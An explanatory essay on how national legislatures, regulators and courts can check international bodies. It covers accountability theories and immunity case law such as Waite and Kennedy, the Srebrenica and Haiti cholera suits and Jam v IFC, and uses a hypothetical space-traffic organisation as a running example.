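# Can national courts and regulators check an international body that governs technology?

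## What would it mean for a country to check an international body?

Governments hand some of their authority over markets, technologies and security risks to international bodies. The United Nations Security Council can order every member state to freeze a person's assets. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank regulators, writes standards for how much capital internationally active banks should hold. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit corporation in California, coordinates the naming system computers use to find websites. All three affect people and companies in countries whose voters did not elect and cannot remove the decision-makers.

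National institutions can still limit what international bodies do. A parliament can reject the treaty that would create one, a regulator can decide how to write an international standard into domestic rules, and a court can strike down the domestic order that carries out an international decision. How well these checks work varies a good deal between countries and between bodies, and the same question would arise for any body that states set up to govern artificial intelligence. A few legal distinctions explain much of the variation.

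### Accountability and control

Checking someone and holding them accountable mean nearly the same thing in everyday speech, but the Dutch scholar of public administration Mark Bovens distinguished the two in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor, such as a minister or an agency, and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. Later scholars usually divide the relationship into the same steps, as in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*.

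Scholars have argued over whether the last step, the possibility of consequences, belongs in the definition of accountability. Bovens thinks it does, because it separates being held to account from merely handing over information. He avoids the word "sanctions" because ombudsmen often have no power to punish anyone but still get people redress. For him, a consequence can be a fine, a resignation, or a veto, where the forum blocks or amends the actor's decision. The forum need not impose the consequence itself. For example, an audit office can expose waste, and parliament can then put pressure on the minister. By this standard, an international body could publish every document it holds and still be unaccountable if no particular forum had the job of reading them and the power to act on them.

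A national check can be a form of accountability or control. Accountability in this sense concerns past conduct. Control is wider and includes steps taken in advance, such as laws, orders and conditions on funding. For example, a parliament that refuses to let its country join an organisation controls its government's choices but does not hold the organisation to account.

Most national checks fall on a country's own officials. When a parliamentary committee questions a minister about her vote in an international council, the minister answers for it. When someone asks a court to annul a regulation that carries out the council's decision, the government's lawyers defend the regulation. The council itself usually takes part in neither proceeding, so these checks affect it only through whatever it needs national officials to do.

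That indirect route would matter less if international bodies policed themselves well. Erika de Wet's *Holding International Institutions Accountable* (2008) examined internal oversight at a range of them, including the World Bank, Interpol and the UN refugee agency, and found most of it rather weak. The committee that put people on the UN's Al-Qaeda and Taliban sanctions list reported to the Security Council, which had the same member states. The World Bank's Inspection Panel took complaints from people affected by the bank's projects, but it could neither bind the bank nor award compensation. De Wet counts public naming and shaming as a consequence, as well as stronger measures such as a veto or a fine, but she still found little that an outsider could rely on. Theorists disagree about whether that outsider should be member states, national voters or a wider public.

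### Three kinds of body

The legal form of a body settles which checks a country has available, and the three bodies above have quite different forms.

The United Nations is a treaty organisation, meaning that states created it by agreement. It has legal personality, so the law treats it as a person separate from its members, and it can own property, sign contracts and bring claims in its own name. Some treaty organisations can also make decisions that their members are legally bound to carry out. The UN mostly makes recommendations, but under the UN Charter the member states agree to carry out the Security Council's decisions, including those they had no part in making.

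The Basel Committee is a network of regulators with no founding treaty and no legal personality. It has 45 members from 28 jurisdictions, all of them central banks or supervisory authorities, according to *International organizations* by KNF, the Polish financial regulator. Under its *Charter*, the committee has no formal supranational authority and its decisions have no legal force. Its standards are soft law, which creates no legal duty until a state adopts it in its own law. Members still commit to writing the standards into domestic rules by a set date and to being reviewed on whether they have done so faithfully. A regulator that ignores a Basel standard breaks no law, but has to explain the gap to the other members.

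ICANN is a private corporation under Californian law whose decisions have worldwide effect. Its power comes from its contracts with the companies that run domains such as .com, and from nearly everyone relying on the same directory of names. Governments advise it but do not own it or sit on its board as members of a treaty would. It lacks the immunity that treaty organisations have, so a company can sue it in an ordinary court, although for most of the world that court is in a foreign country. Jonathan Koppell, whom Bovens cites, used ICANN as the case study in an article on what he called "multiple accountabilities disorder". He separates five meanings of accountability, from transparency to responsiveness, and an organisation that tries to satisfy all of them at once can end up satisfying none.

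De Wet argues that a body's duty to account should depend on its actual effect on people's rights and interests, whatever its legal form. That is a sensible test of who should be accountable, but courts work with legal forms. A judge who can review a regulation that carries out a Security Council decision may have nothing to review in a Basel standard that has not yet become law.

### How an international decision reaches a national court

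A person who objects to what an international organisation has done will usually think first of suing it, but a legal rule called immunity stops national courts from hearing the case. The usual justification is that an organisation with thirty members could not do its work if each member's judges could give it orders.

The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for developing international law, has been drafting guidelines on settling disputes that involve international organisations. Rolf Einar Fife explained on behalf of the drafting committee, in *Settlement of disputes to which international organizations are parties* (2026), that the purpose of immunity is to protect the independent and effective functioning of the organisation. Some members wanted the guideline to say that states "shall" respect immunity and others preferred "should", so they compromised on immunity that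 "is to be respected". Under the next guidelines, organisations are to provide suitable ways of settling disputes with private parties. Where negotiation or mediation fails, a person should have access to a court or to a reasonable alternative such as arbitration or an administrative tribunal. The Commission adopted the draft on first reading on 29 May 2026, according to the University of Vienna's *ILC Guidelines on settlement of dispute to which International Organizations are parties* (2026), so the text is not final, and guidelines of this kind are not binding. Judges have split on what a national court should do when an organisation offers no alternative at all.

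An international organisation's immunity does not cover the national measures that carry out its decisions. When the Security Council orders an asset freeze, for example, a bank freezes the account because domestic or European Union law requires it to. That law, rule or order is the implementing measure, and the national or EU authority that issued it has to answer for it in court. De Wet calls the result incidental review: a person challenges the implementing measure, and the judges may end up examining the international decision behind it.

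An international rule has direct effect when people can rely on it in a national court without an implementing measure. Whether treaties can have direct effect depends first on the country. The Rule of Law Education Centre's *Monist and Dualist Legal Systems* gives France as an example of a monist system, in which international and domestic law form a single legal order. It gives Australia as an example of a dualist system, in which a treaty binds the country towards other countries but has no effect in its courts until a statute makes it part of domestic law. Many countries fit neither label neatly. The US Constitution makes treaties part of the law of the land, yet the United States ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights on the express understanding that it created no obligations enforceable in the federal courts.

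In a dualist country, the legislature can still stop a ratified treaty from taking effect in domestic law by refusing to pass the necessary statute. *The Global Evolution of Foreign Relations Law* (Cope, Verdier and Versteeg, 2021) cites the trade lawyer John Jackson for the view that this step is a democratic check on treaty-making. If the legislature refuses, however, the country may be in breach of a promise it has already made to others. In a monist country, the legislature can object only before ratification. An earlier survey of 101 countries from 1815 to 2013, Verdier and Versteeg's *International Law in National Legal Systems*, found a move towards both direct effect and requiring legislative approval of treaties in advance. If that is right, parliaments have on the whole been gaining influence before ratification and losing some after it.

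Cope and colleagues traced how 108 countries chose these rules over almost two centuries and found that legal origins and colonial history account for most of the choices. Countries that inherited a model from Britain or France mostly kept it after independence, and changes tended to follow major political upheavals. The strength of a country's checks is therefore largely inherited, and few countries chose their rules with international bodies in mind. Treaty drafters who assume that every member has similar checks will be wrong about some of them.

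### Five points of control

A country can intervene at five stages: when it joins the body, when it instructs its delegates, when it implements a decision, when someone litigates, and when it refuses to comply or leaves. To see how these stages differ, suppose that thirty countries sign a treaty creating an Orbital Traffic Organisation, whose council can make binding decisions by a two-thirds vote to prevent collisions in space. One of them is Norland, a dualist country with a growing satellite industry.

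When a country joins an international body, the government negotiates and the legislature approves, and a constitutional court sometimes rules on whether the constitution permits the transfer of power. The legislature's say varies. Cope and colleagues describe the British rule, in an act of 2010, that the government may not ratify a treaty if the House of Commons votes against it, though it can put the treaty forward again. An American president can often choose among a treaty that needs two thirds of the Senate, an agreement that needs a majority in both houses, and an agreement that needs no vote in Congress. Norland's parliament approves the treaty on condition that the transport minister reports to it before every important vote in the council. Parliament's bargaining power is greatest at this stage because nothing yet binds the country, but members have to guess at decisions that the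 council will take years later.

**Instructing delegates.** Five years on, the council considers a twelve-month ban on new licences for satellites between 500 and 600 kilometres up. Ministries and regulators normally write the delegate's instructions, and a parliamentary committee may help. Bovens describes Denmark's committee on European affairs as very active, and notes that ministers sometimes change a position when they have to justify it before they travel. Norland's committee presses for a six-month ban that exempts satellites companies have already built. The delegate argues for this and loses by 21 votes to 9. In a body that works by consensus, as the Basel Committee does, the same instruction could have stopped the proposal. But the Basel Committee's members are the regulators themselves, with authority to commit their own institutions, so a parliament may have nobody to instruct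 at this stage.

A country can check an international body when it implements the body's decisions. The council's ban binds Norland as a state, but it does not yet bind the Norland company that has 40 satellites in a warehouse, because the space regulator needs a domestic rule before it can refuse a licence. The ministry drafts one. The council's text does not define a "new" licence, and the ministry decides that 12 of the satellites fall under a permit from the year before. Officials' discretion depends on the wording. De Wet distinguishes broadly worded decisions, which let states choose the means, from narrowly worded ones, which leave them almost no choice. Soft law gives states even more discretion, and the legislature or regulator that writes the domestic rule holds most of the power to check the standard.

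National courts can check an international body only when someone brings a case. The company wants to launch the other 28 satellites but cannot sue the organisation, which has immunity, so it sues the ministry. It argues that the rule destroys the value of its property without a hearing, and that the treaty gave the council power to manage traffic but not to ban licences. To decide the second argument, the court conducts ultra vires review, which checks whether a body has acted outside the powers given to it. The judges might uphold the rule, read it narrowly or annul it. If they annul it, the company can launch, but Norland remains under its international duty and the ban continues in the other 29 countries. Some treaties expect national courts to step in. De Wet notes that under the international trademark registration system, a third party can challenge a registration in a national court,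 which can refuse to recognise the trademark in that country.

The government usually decides whether to refuse to comply or to leave, though some constitutions require the legislature's permission to withdraw from a treaty. Norland could decline to apply the ban, but that would breach the treaty and invite retaliation. It could also leave lawfully, but the treaty requires a year's notice, and by then the ban will have expired. In practice, requiring parliament's consent to withdrawal restrains the national government rather than the organisation, and Cope and colleagues observe that this restraint makes the country's promises more credible to its partners.

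The threat to refuse or leave matters only if the organisation needs the country. Suppose half of the world's commercial launches take off from Norland. That makes it a host state, a country where the body or the activity it governs is located. If Norland refused to apply the ban, the ban would have little effect, and the other members would have good reason to offer the exemption they voted down. If Norland instead has no launch site and its company buys its launches abroad, refusing would not get the company's satellites launched.

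## Which theories say who should hold such a body to account?

Scholars of accountability beyond the state mostly agree on what accountability means but disagree about who is entitled to demand it. Suppose that, in the Orbital Traffic Organisation example, Norland's delegate had voted for the twelve-month ban on new satellite licences, and the company still asked a Norland court to annul the rule that carries out the ban. Scholars would disagree about whether the court may refuse to give effect to a binding decision that its own government supported.

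### Those who gave the power, or those who feel it

In *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, Grant and Keohane (2005) trace much of the dispute over global institutions to two rival models of who should hold power to account. Under the delegation model, a body should answer to those who entrusted it with power, while under the participation model it should answer to those its decisions affect. The two models judge the World Bank differently. Its officers answer to the governments that created and fund it, and Grant and Keohane observe that senior officials who badly antagonise the US government have to resign. The delegation model treats this as proper. Campaigners who say the bank is accountable to nobody mean that it does not answer to the poor people living near its projects.

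Delegation can make a body an agent or a trustee, and the difference matters in court. An agent should do what its principal wants, as an employee does. A trustee, such as a judge, uses its own judgement within the powers and purposes of an office, and may have to defy those who appointed it. If the council is only its members' agent, Norland's vote was an instruction that the council followed, and the company's complaint is against its own government. If the council is a trustee, a court can still ask whether banning licences falls within the council's office, however Norland voted.

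The participation model seems to favour the company, which loses a year's business and had no hearing. But operators in other countries, whose satellites a collision would destroy, are affected too, and nobody represents them in a Norland court. Grant and Keohane's main objection to the model is that being affected by the same decision does not make people a public. Anyone who buys petrol is affected by the oil cartel OPEC, so the model would entitle them to join its deliberations. They also cite surveys from the 1990s, covering 70 countries, in which only 15 per cent of people identified mainly with their continent or the world. Defenders of participation can reply that it need not mean global elections, since bodies can publish drafts and invite comments, and voters can press their own governments. Grant and Keohane accept much of this but warn that national democracy can work against foreigners,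 and that relying on it could widen the gap between rich countries, which are generally more democratic, and poor ones.

Their practical proposal is to stop looking for one form of accountability, and they list seven that already operate in world politics.

| Mechanism | Who demands the account | What it can cost | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Heads of the organisation | A subordinate's career | The UN Secretary-General's authority over staff |
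| Supervisory | Member states | Freedom to act, or loss of office | The executive boards of the World Bank and IMF |
| Fiscal | Funders | Part of the budget | Governments withholding UN dues |
| Legal | Courts | Anything from narrower authority to prison | The International Criminal Court |
| Market | Investors and consumers | Access to capital, or its price | Lenders refusing to finance governments during a financial crisis |
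| Peer | Similar organisations | Their cooperation | A marine certification body checking Greenpeace's claims against Shell |
| Public reputational | Peers and the wider public | Prestige and influence | The United States losing influence by acting alone |

National institutions can hold such a body to account mainly through supervisory, fiscal and legal means. Grant and Keohane count a country's courts among its means of supervision and suggest that courts in democracies could demand due process from the IMF and the World Bank. In their view, national checks work when the country has something the body needs, such as money or a vote.

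They conclude that multilateral organisations are more accountable than firms, campaign groups or informal networks of regulators, because states supervise and fund them closely. The one comparative rating they cite does little to support that ranking. In 2003 the One World Trust scored five multilateral organisations, six firms and seven campaign groups, and each type's average rank fell between 9 and 10. However, the rating covered matters such as complaint procedures and access to information, which reveal little about who can impose a sanction.

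A more serious difficulty is that only the powerful can use most of the sanctions in the table. Grant and Keohane acknowledge that the main lines of accountability run to powerful states, and that small, poor countries cannot systematically hold anyone to account. They answer that limiting fraud and abuse is worth doing even where broad participation cannot be achieved. *The Scope of Accountability of International Organisations*, a later article that builds on their work, treats the exercise of power, an organisation's institutional design and the amount of public attention it attracts as three conditions that shape which kinds of accountability it can deliver. The article also allows that these kinds may contradict one another.

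### Domestic law from below and procedures from above

Lawyers approached the problem through administrative law, the rules that require government agencies to hear people, give reasons and submit to review. In *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law*, Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart (2005) argued that much of what international bodies do is administration and ought to meet similar standards. They rejected the traditional defence that such bodies answer to states, which answer to their own voters and courts. In their view, having to implement international standards domestically no longer gives a country much real independence, because the standards have already constrained what its officials can decide.

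One theory describes two ways to create the law needed to hold such a body to account. Under the top-down approach, the body itself adopts hearings, consultations and an independent reviewer. Under the bottom-up approach, each country extends its own administrative law to cover its officials' part in international decisions, and its courts might set aside a decision that infringes rights or follows a flawed procedure. The body then answers to the people it regulates, and the sanction is that a court annuls its decision or refuses to recognise it.

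One of the three, the American lawyer Richard Stewart, worked out the bottom-up approach for the United States. Stewart (2005), in *U.S. Administrative Law*, asked whether a court should review a rule that carries out an international decision as strictly as a purely domestic rule (parity), less strictly (parity minus) or more strictly (parity plus). American judges have not settled on one of these positions. In 1975 American fishing boats challenged regulations that the International Pacific Halibut Commission had issued and the Secretary of State had approved. A federal appeals court refused to review them because it held that the law leaves the president's actions in foreign affairs to his discretion. Four years later the same court held that judges could review fishing regulations issued under a Pacific salmon convention.

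The halibut case is similar to Norland's, and the court's answer was no. The argument for this is that a government needs confidentiality to negotiate and must implement agreements promptly to be believed, and that review lets domestic industries block agreements that benefit the country as a whole.

On the parity-plus view, a government's agreement is a reason for more suspicion. Negotiators meet far away behind closed doors, and they may use the talks to escape political checks at home. The officials who write the domestic rule are often the ones who agreed to the standard, so the reasons they give may only justify a decision already made. A court that looks only at the domestic stage can miss that decision. In 2004, for example, the US Supreme Court held that the transport department need not study the environmental effects of admitting Mexican trucks, because the North American trade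 agreement and federal statutes left it no choice. Stewart sees this as a clear case of an international norm bypassing domestic procedure.

The bottom-up approach could make a body unworkable if thirty countries each applied their own procedural demands, and the courts of powerful states would have the most influence over it. The top-down approach avoids multiple sets of national demands, but powerful states distrust strongly legalised regimes, and formal procedure can destroy the informality that makes a network useful. Kingsbury and colleagues concede that neither approach is satisfactory alone, and offer the partial answer that courts can adjust how much they defer. Stewart adds that one approach can prompt the other. When athletes challenged anti-doping rulings in national courts, the international sports federations responded by giving accused athletes procedural rights and review by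 an independent tribunal.

Global administrative lawyers expect national checks to work best on networks such as the Basel Committee, whose members already answer to domestic law. A treaty organisation is much harder to check this way.

### A hierarchy of norms

Constitutionalists think the problem here is the lack of an agreed order of precedence. In their model, international law has, or is acquiring, something like a constitution, with some norms ranking above others. They point to Article 103 of the UN Charter, under which a member's Charter obligations prevail over its other treaty obligations, and to peremptory norms, such as the ban on genocide, from which no state may depart. De Wet has defended a version of this view. On this view, an international body answers to higher law and to whichever court applies it, and its decisions are invalid if they conflict with a higher norm.

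In this model, national judges enforce the shared hierarchy. The Norland court could refuse the ban if it violated a peremptory norm or, in more generous versions of the model, a fundamental human right. It could not refuse the ban merely because Norland's constitution protects satellite companies better than most constitutions do. The delegate's vote makes no difference, because a government's vote cannot release it from either a higher norm or an ordinary one.

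The objection is that nobody has agreed on the hierarchy or on a court to enforce it. It is still unsettled whether the International Court of Justice can review the Security Council. Many constitutional courts reverse the hierarchy by putting their own constitution at the top. Kingsbury and colleagues add that an order built on individual rights lacks a social basis where states do not share a commitment to those rights.

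Mattias Kumm, a German constitutional theorist, offered a way round this in *The Legitimacy of International Law* (2004) by giving up strict ranking but keeping constitutional principles. He argues that courts should presume that international law deserves obedience, but that this presumption weakens if the matter did not need international regulation, the procedure was poor or the result is seriously unjust. Under this approach, the Norland judges would look closely at how the council had reached its decision. The German Constitutional Court's *Solange* ("so long as") rulings are similarly conditional, as the court holds back while European institutions protect rights adequately. Kumm's revision makes constitutionalism more workable, but it leaves the final assessment with the national judge, which the hierarchy was in large part meant to avoid.

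### No last word

Nico Krisch, the third of the global administrative lawyers, came to think that no such hierarchy was available and that its absence was not a defect. The 2005 article had already outlined a model in which national courts and international institutions challenge one another, each by its own standards. He developed this model into a theory of pluralism in *Beyond Constitutionalism* (2010). In this theory, national, regional and global legal orders each claim authority, no common rule ranks them, and conflicts end through mutual accommodation or stay open.

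An international body answers to several publics, including national voters, the community of states and people affected across borders, and none automatically takes priority. A national court can sanction the body by refusing to recognise its decisions. Norland's court may do this even though Norland's government voted for the ban, because the vote settles the country's position under the treaty but not under its constitution. In *Kadi* (2008), the EU's highest court reasoned in roughly this way when it annulled the European measure that froze a man's assets on the UN Security Council's orders.

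Pluralists expect such refusals to improve international bodies over time, and some evidence suggests they can. Three Swedish citizens on the UN's terrorism sanctions list challenged the European regulations that implemented it. They lost their request for interim relief, but soon afterwards the sanctions committee removed two of them from the list and set up a general procedure for requesting removal. This was a concession to litigation that had not yet succeeded, but a limited one. Kingsbury and colleagues call the procedure highly problematic because listed people had no procedural rights of their own and had to rely on a government to take up their case.

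The legal objection to pluralism is that no court could tell the company whether the treaty or Norland's constitution governs its licence. The objection about power is that if every court may refuse, a refusal in a host state will count for far more than one elsewhere. Krisch replies that powerful states would also have the largest say in writing a fixed hierarchy, and that open conflict leaves weaker parties more room to contest that power. He is probably right that hierarchies favour the states that write them, but it is less clear that a small country gains much from being free to refuse if nobody has to respond.

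### Networks of overseers

The British public law scholars Carol Harlow and Richard Rawlings put less weight on which institution has the final say. Their *Promoting Accountability in Multilevel Governance* (2007) concerns the European Union, where a decision may pass through the Commission, a committee of national officials and a national ministry before it affects anyone. No single parliament or court can examine the whole process. They proposed accountability networks, in which institutions that specialise in one kind of oversight, such as courts or ombudsmen, support each other across levels of government.

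Harlow and Rawlings want the overseers to form networks as well as the regulators. The better-known idea, which Kingsbury and colleagues attribute to Anne-Marie Slaughter, is that networks of regulators are acceptable because each official is accountable in their own country. In Harlow and Rawlings's model, the sanction depends on an ombudsman being able to pass a case to a court, and national checks work when such a link exists. For example, an EU judge who doubts a European rule can refer the question to the Court of Justice. The Orbital Traffic Organisation has no court, so the Norland judges could not refer a question in this way, and the model is little help in deciding whether to refuse.

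Networks can also blur responsibility, because each overseer can assume that another will act. Grant and Keohane warn that cooperation among regulators easily becomes collusion against outsiders unless the members' interests differ, and overseers who depend on each other's goodwill might also collude. Auditors and judges may be less prone to this because they have no joint policy to defend. Experience with the UN's Oil-for-Food programme in Iraq suggests that overlapping scrutiny can produce results. From 2003, legislative committees, judicial bodies and international inquiries investigated the programme, and recommendations for reforming the UN followed. But nobody had planned these investigations as a network, and they left awkward questions about immunity, which inquiry should take priority and whether one could use evidence gathered by another.

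### What the government's vote is worth

Much of the disagreement is about whether Norland's vote carries its people's consent. If it does, a court that rejects the ban lets the country break its promise, and other governments would have less reason to trust its next one. If the vote is only something officials did in a closed meeting, it is little evidence of what parliament or the company would have accepted.

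The government's vote is a stronger answer to some complaints than to others. If the company argues that six months would have been long enough, judges have no obvious reason to reconsider the question, because the government already weighed it and agreed to twelve. The vote is a weaker answer if the company complains that the treaty never gave the council power over licences, because Norland's parliament approved that treaty and a delegate cannot expand it by voting. The same is true if the company complains that it had no hearing, because the government cannot waive the company's right to one. Trustee theorists, constitutionalists and pluralists could all accept some review on these last two grounds, though they would disagree about whose law sets the limits. A defender of parity minus would still object that a good lawyer could rewrite almost any complaint about policy as a complaint about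 powers.

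## Can anyone sue the body itself?

The satellite company in the Orbital Traffic Organisation example could sue Norland's ministry over its rule. When an organisation harms people more directly, they often have no national rule to challenge. If an organisation dismisses an employee, or finances a power station that ruins a fishery, there may be no government action for a court to review, and the victims' only way to get to court is to sue the organisation itself.

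### Where immunity comes from

An international organisation's immunity can come from its founding treaty, a general convention covering many organisations, an agreement with the country where it has its offices, or a national statute. Many organisations have more than one of these sources. The founding treaty of the European Space Agency (ESA) grants immunity in an annex. The charter of the International Monetary Fund preserves absolute immunity, according to *Jam v. International Finance Corp* (2019), a case note in the *American Journal of International Law*.

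The UN's own immunity comes from a 1946 convention, while related bodies such as the World Health Organization come under the *Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the Specialized Agencies* (1947). Section 4 makes these agencies immune from "every form of legal process" unless they have expressly waived immunity in a particular case. A waiver never extends to enforcement, so a claimant who won could not seize the agency's bank account and would depend on the agency to pay. The agencies' premises and archives are also inviolable, so a court cannot compel access to much of the evidence.

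Headquarters agreements adjust the general rules for one country, and the 1947 convention lets a state and an agency agree to extend or limit the agency's immunity. In 1967, ESA's predecessor, which had an operations centre in Darmstadt, agreed with West Germany that staff who could not use its own appeals board could go to the German courts. When ESA later replaced that organisation, two German labour courts held that ESA was not bound by that promise.

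In the United States, the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945 gives the organisations it covers the same immunity as foreign governments. The president can withhold, withdraw or limit this immunity based on what an organisation does.

Immunity keeps an organisation free of any one member's judges and lets it apply the same staff rules everywhere. The German government has argued that organisations could not work if they had to adapt to every member's law. Countries that want to host organisations have another reason to grant immunity. Justice Stephen Breyer of the US Supreme Court read the 1945 act as part of an effort to attract headquarters to the United States.

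The organisation itself decides whether to waive its immunity. ESA's governing council must do so where immunity would impede justice and a waiver would not harm the agency, but the council judges whether those conditions are met. Under the 1947 convention, a member state that thinks a UN agency has abused its immunity must consult the agency and, if they disagree, go to the International Court of Justice. The state may withhold the immunity only if the court finds an abuse. Private claimants have no part in this procedure.

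In return for immunity, section 31 of the 1947 convention requires each agency to provide "appropriate modes of settlement" for contract disputes and other private claims, and the UN has a similar duty under its own convention. Neither section sets out what a national judge should do when an organisation has kept its immunity but failed in this duty.

### Waite and Kennedy: was there another way to complain?

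European courts take their test for immunity from *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints that states have violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 6 of the convention gives everyone the right to have a tribunal decide disputes about their civil rights, but immunity prevents the court that would normally hear a dispute from deciding it.

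Richard Waite and Terry Kennedy were British programmers who had worked at ESA's Darmstadt centre since 1977 on contracts with outside firms. After one of those firms let their contracts lapse at the end of 1990, Waite and Kennedy sued ESA, arguing that German law on temporary workers had made them the agency's employees. ESA claimed immunity and won at three levels of the German labour courts. They also asked ESA's council to waive the agency's immunity, and the council refused in December 1992.

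They then complained to the Strasbourg court about Germany, because an international organisation cannot be a defendant there. The court had to decide whether Germany had violated Article 6 by recognising ESA's immunity. It reasoned that the right to a court can be limited, but only if the limit pursues a legitimate aim, is proportionate to it, and leaves the essence of the right intact. It accepted that protecting organisations from unilateral interference was a legitimate aim. On proportionality, it said "a material factor" was whether the claimants had "reasonable alternative means" of protecting their rights.

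The court found that the two men had other reasonable ways to protect their rights. ESA had an independent appeals board that heard disputes with staff, and the men could also have claimed damages from the firms that had hired them out. The judges added that the proportionality test could not be used to force an international organisation to litigate in national courts over working conditions set by national labour law. They held unanimously that Germany had not violated the convention.

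The result was more contestable than the court's unanimity suggests. The European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined cases before the court did, had reached the same conclusion by only 17 votes to 15. One dissenter, whose opinion the legal database Lexploria reproduces, thought the immunity disproportionate. He accepted that it was doubtful whether such national legislation could apply to an organisation with its own staff rules, but thought that doubt should not be settled by removing the matter from judicial review.

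Waite and Kennedy's access to ESA's appeals board was also less certain than the judgment implies. The board heard complaints from "staff members", and whether they were staff was in dispute. The Strasbourg judges answered that the board could have ruled on its own jurisdiction. On this reading, claimants have to try an organisation's internal procedure even when it may well refuse to hear them, and a national court need not find that it would have heard them.

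### Srebrenica and Haiti: no alternative at all

The phrase "a material factor" left open whether courts must deny immunity when no alternative exists. The Strasbourg court faced this question in a case about the massacre at Srebrenica, a UN-declared safe area in Bosnia where Dutch peacekeepers were stationed. Bosnian Serb forces attacked it in July 1995 and killed between 8,000 and 10,000 people, according to the International Crimes Database's *Mothers of Srebrenica et al v. State of The Netherlands*. Ten individuals and a foundation representing about 6,000 surviving relatives sued the UN and the Dutch state in the Netherlands for failing to prevent the killings.

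The Dutch Supreme Court held on 13 April 2012 that the UN was immune from a claim by relatives of people killed at Srebrenica, as Vlas (2013) recounts in *State of the Netherlands v. Hasan Nuhanović*, his advice to the same court on a related claim. The relatives then complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which declared their complaint inadmissible in *Stichting Mothers of Srebrenica and Others against the Netherlands* (2013). The court accepted that they had no other way of bringing a claim against the UN, but held that this did not by itself make immunity a violation of Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. It reasoned that military operations under the Security Council's powers were fundamental to the UN's work, and that letting national courts judge them would allow individual states to interfere. It held that immunity applied even though the claim concerned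 genocide.

Maria Irene Papa, an international lawyer at La Sapienza university in Rome, argued that the court should have presumed the UN's immunity rules to be consistent with human rights. It could then have granted immunity only if claimants had another remedy, which would have given the UN a strong reason to set up a claims procedure. But the court's worry about interference is harder to dismiss for a military operation than for an employment dispute, because governments might stop contributing troops if they feared that their own courts or their allies' would order them to pay damages.

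The relatives did win part of their claim against the other defendant, the Netherlands. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court held the state liable for 10 per cent of the damages for the deaths of about 350 men whom Dutch soldiers had sent away from their compound. The claim succeeded because the soldiers' conduct at that point counted as the conduct of the Dutch state, which had no immunity in its own courts.

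American courts reached a similar result on the UN's immunity without any balancing. In 2010 the UN moved peacekeepers to Haiti from Nepal, where cholera infections were rising. Their base discharged raw sewage into a source of the local water supply. More than 10,000 people died in the epidemic that followed, according to Quimbee's *Georges v. United Nations*, a brief for law students. The UN refused to consider compensation claims from victims and their families, who then sued in New York.

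The Haiti cholera case depended on how two sections of the UN's 1946 convention relate. Section 2 gives the UN immunity unless it has expressly waived it, and section 29 obliges the UN to provide ways of settling private claims. José Cabranes, who wrote the opinion of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, framed the main issue as whether the UN had to fulfil section 29 to enjoy immunity under section 2. The claimants argued that it did, because the UN could not keep the benefit of the bargain while ignoring its side. The trial judge had rejected this argument in January 2015. *SDNY Finds UN Immune in Haiti Cholera Case* (Opinio Juris, 2015) summarises his reasoning that any failure to offer a settlement procedure did not remove the requirement of an express waiver. The appeals court affirmed his decision in August 2016, holding that fulfilling the obligation to settle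 claims was not a condition of immunity.

In *LaVenture et al v United Nations*, a second group of victims argued that the UN had expressly waived its immunity by repeatedly saying it would accept liability for damage that peacekeepers caused outside operational necessity. That suit failed too. Section 2 requires an organisation to have agreed to a lawsuit in a particular case, and accepting liability in general terms does not show that it has.

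Philip Alston, a UN special rapporteur on human rights, called the UN's position "morally unconscionable, legally indefensible and politically self-defeating". The legal blog Letters Blogatory's *Case of the Day* (2016) disputes that the position was legally indefensible, since the UN had just won, but agrees that the UN ought to offer the victims some process. In December 2016 the UN Secretary-General apologised to Haitians and announced a plan worth about $400 million, which relied on voluntary contributions. Most of the money never arrived. Criticism may have led to the apology, but the victims had no enforceable claim to any payment.

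### The European Patent Office

The alternative-means test has the best chance of defeating immunity in employment disputes, and it came close to doing so in the Dutch courts against the European Patent Office. The Office grants patents for most of Europe from Munich and has a large branch near The Hague. In 2013 it restricted its employees' right to strike, and it also blocked a staff union's emails to them. Employees could complain to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, but unions could not bring a case there in their own name.

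In February 2015 the Court of Appeal in The Hague held that this left the unions with no reasonable alternative, and rejected the Office's immunity. It ordered the Office to unblock the emails, stop applying some of the strike rules and admit the unions to collective bargaining. The Dutch justice minister then instructed bailiffs not to enforce the judgment, because enforcement would breach the country's obligations to the Office. In January 2017 the Dutch Supreme Court reversed the judgment, reasoning that the unions' interests were protected well enough because individual employees could challenge the strike rules before the tribunal.

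In 2021 the tribunal ruled that the strike rules were unlawful. The Dutch Supreme Court was therefore right that the alternative could work, although the Office had applied the rules for eight years before the tribunal ruled.

Several firms that had lost patent cases before the Office's internal boards of appeal complained to the German Constitutional Court that the boards were not independent enough to count as proper courts. Their complaint was against Germany, for handing power to an institution without adequate legal protection, rather than against the Office itself. In November 2022 the court rejected the complaints as inadmissible because the firms had not shown that protection at the Office fell generally and manifestly below the minimum the German constitution requires, particularly after the Office's member states reorganised the boards in 2016. The court uses a similar standard,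 which lawyers call equivalent protection, when it reviews implementing measures.

These judges asked whether a system of review was adequate overall, as the Strasbourg court had done with ESA. Claimants who lose under such a test can still benefit if an organisation improves its procedures to pass it. The litigation's contribution is hard to judge in this case, because the Office's own judges and outside lawyers had been criticising the boards' position for years.

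### Jam v International Finance Corporation

The United States took a different approach under its 1945 statute. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that lends to private companies, is based in Washington. It lent $450 million to Coastal Gujarat Power, an Indian company, to help build the coal-fired Tata Mundra power station. The loan required the company to follow environmental and social plans. An audit by the IFC's ombudsman found that the company had not complied, and that the IFC had neither supervised it adequately nor withdrawn the money.

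In 2015 Budha Ismail Jam and other local farmers and fishermen sued the IFC for negligence, nuisance and trespass, among other claims, saying that the plant had contaminated their land, air and water. They sued in Washington because the IFC has immunity in India. The lower courts dismissed the case, holding that international organisations had virtually absolute immunity.

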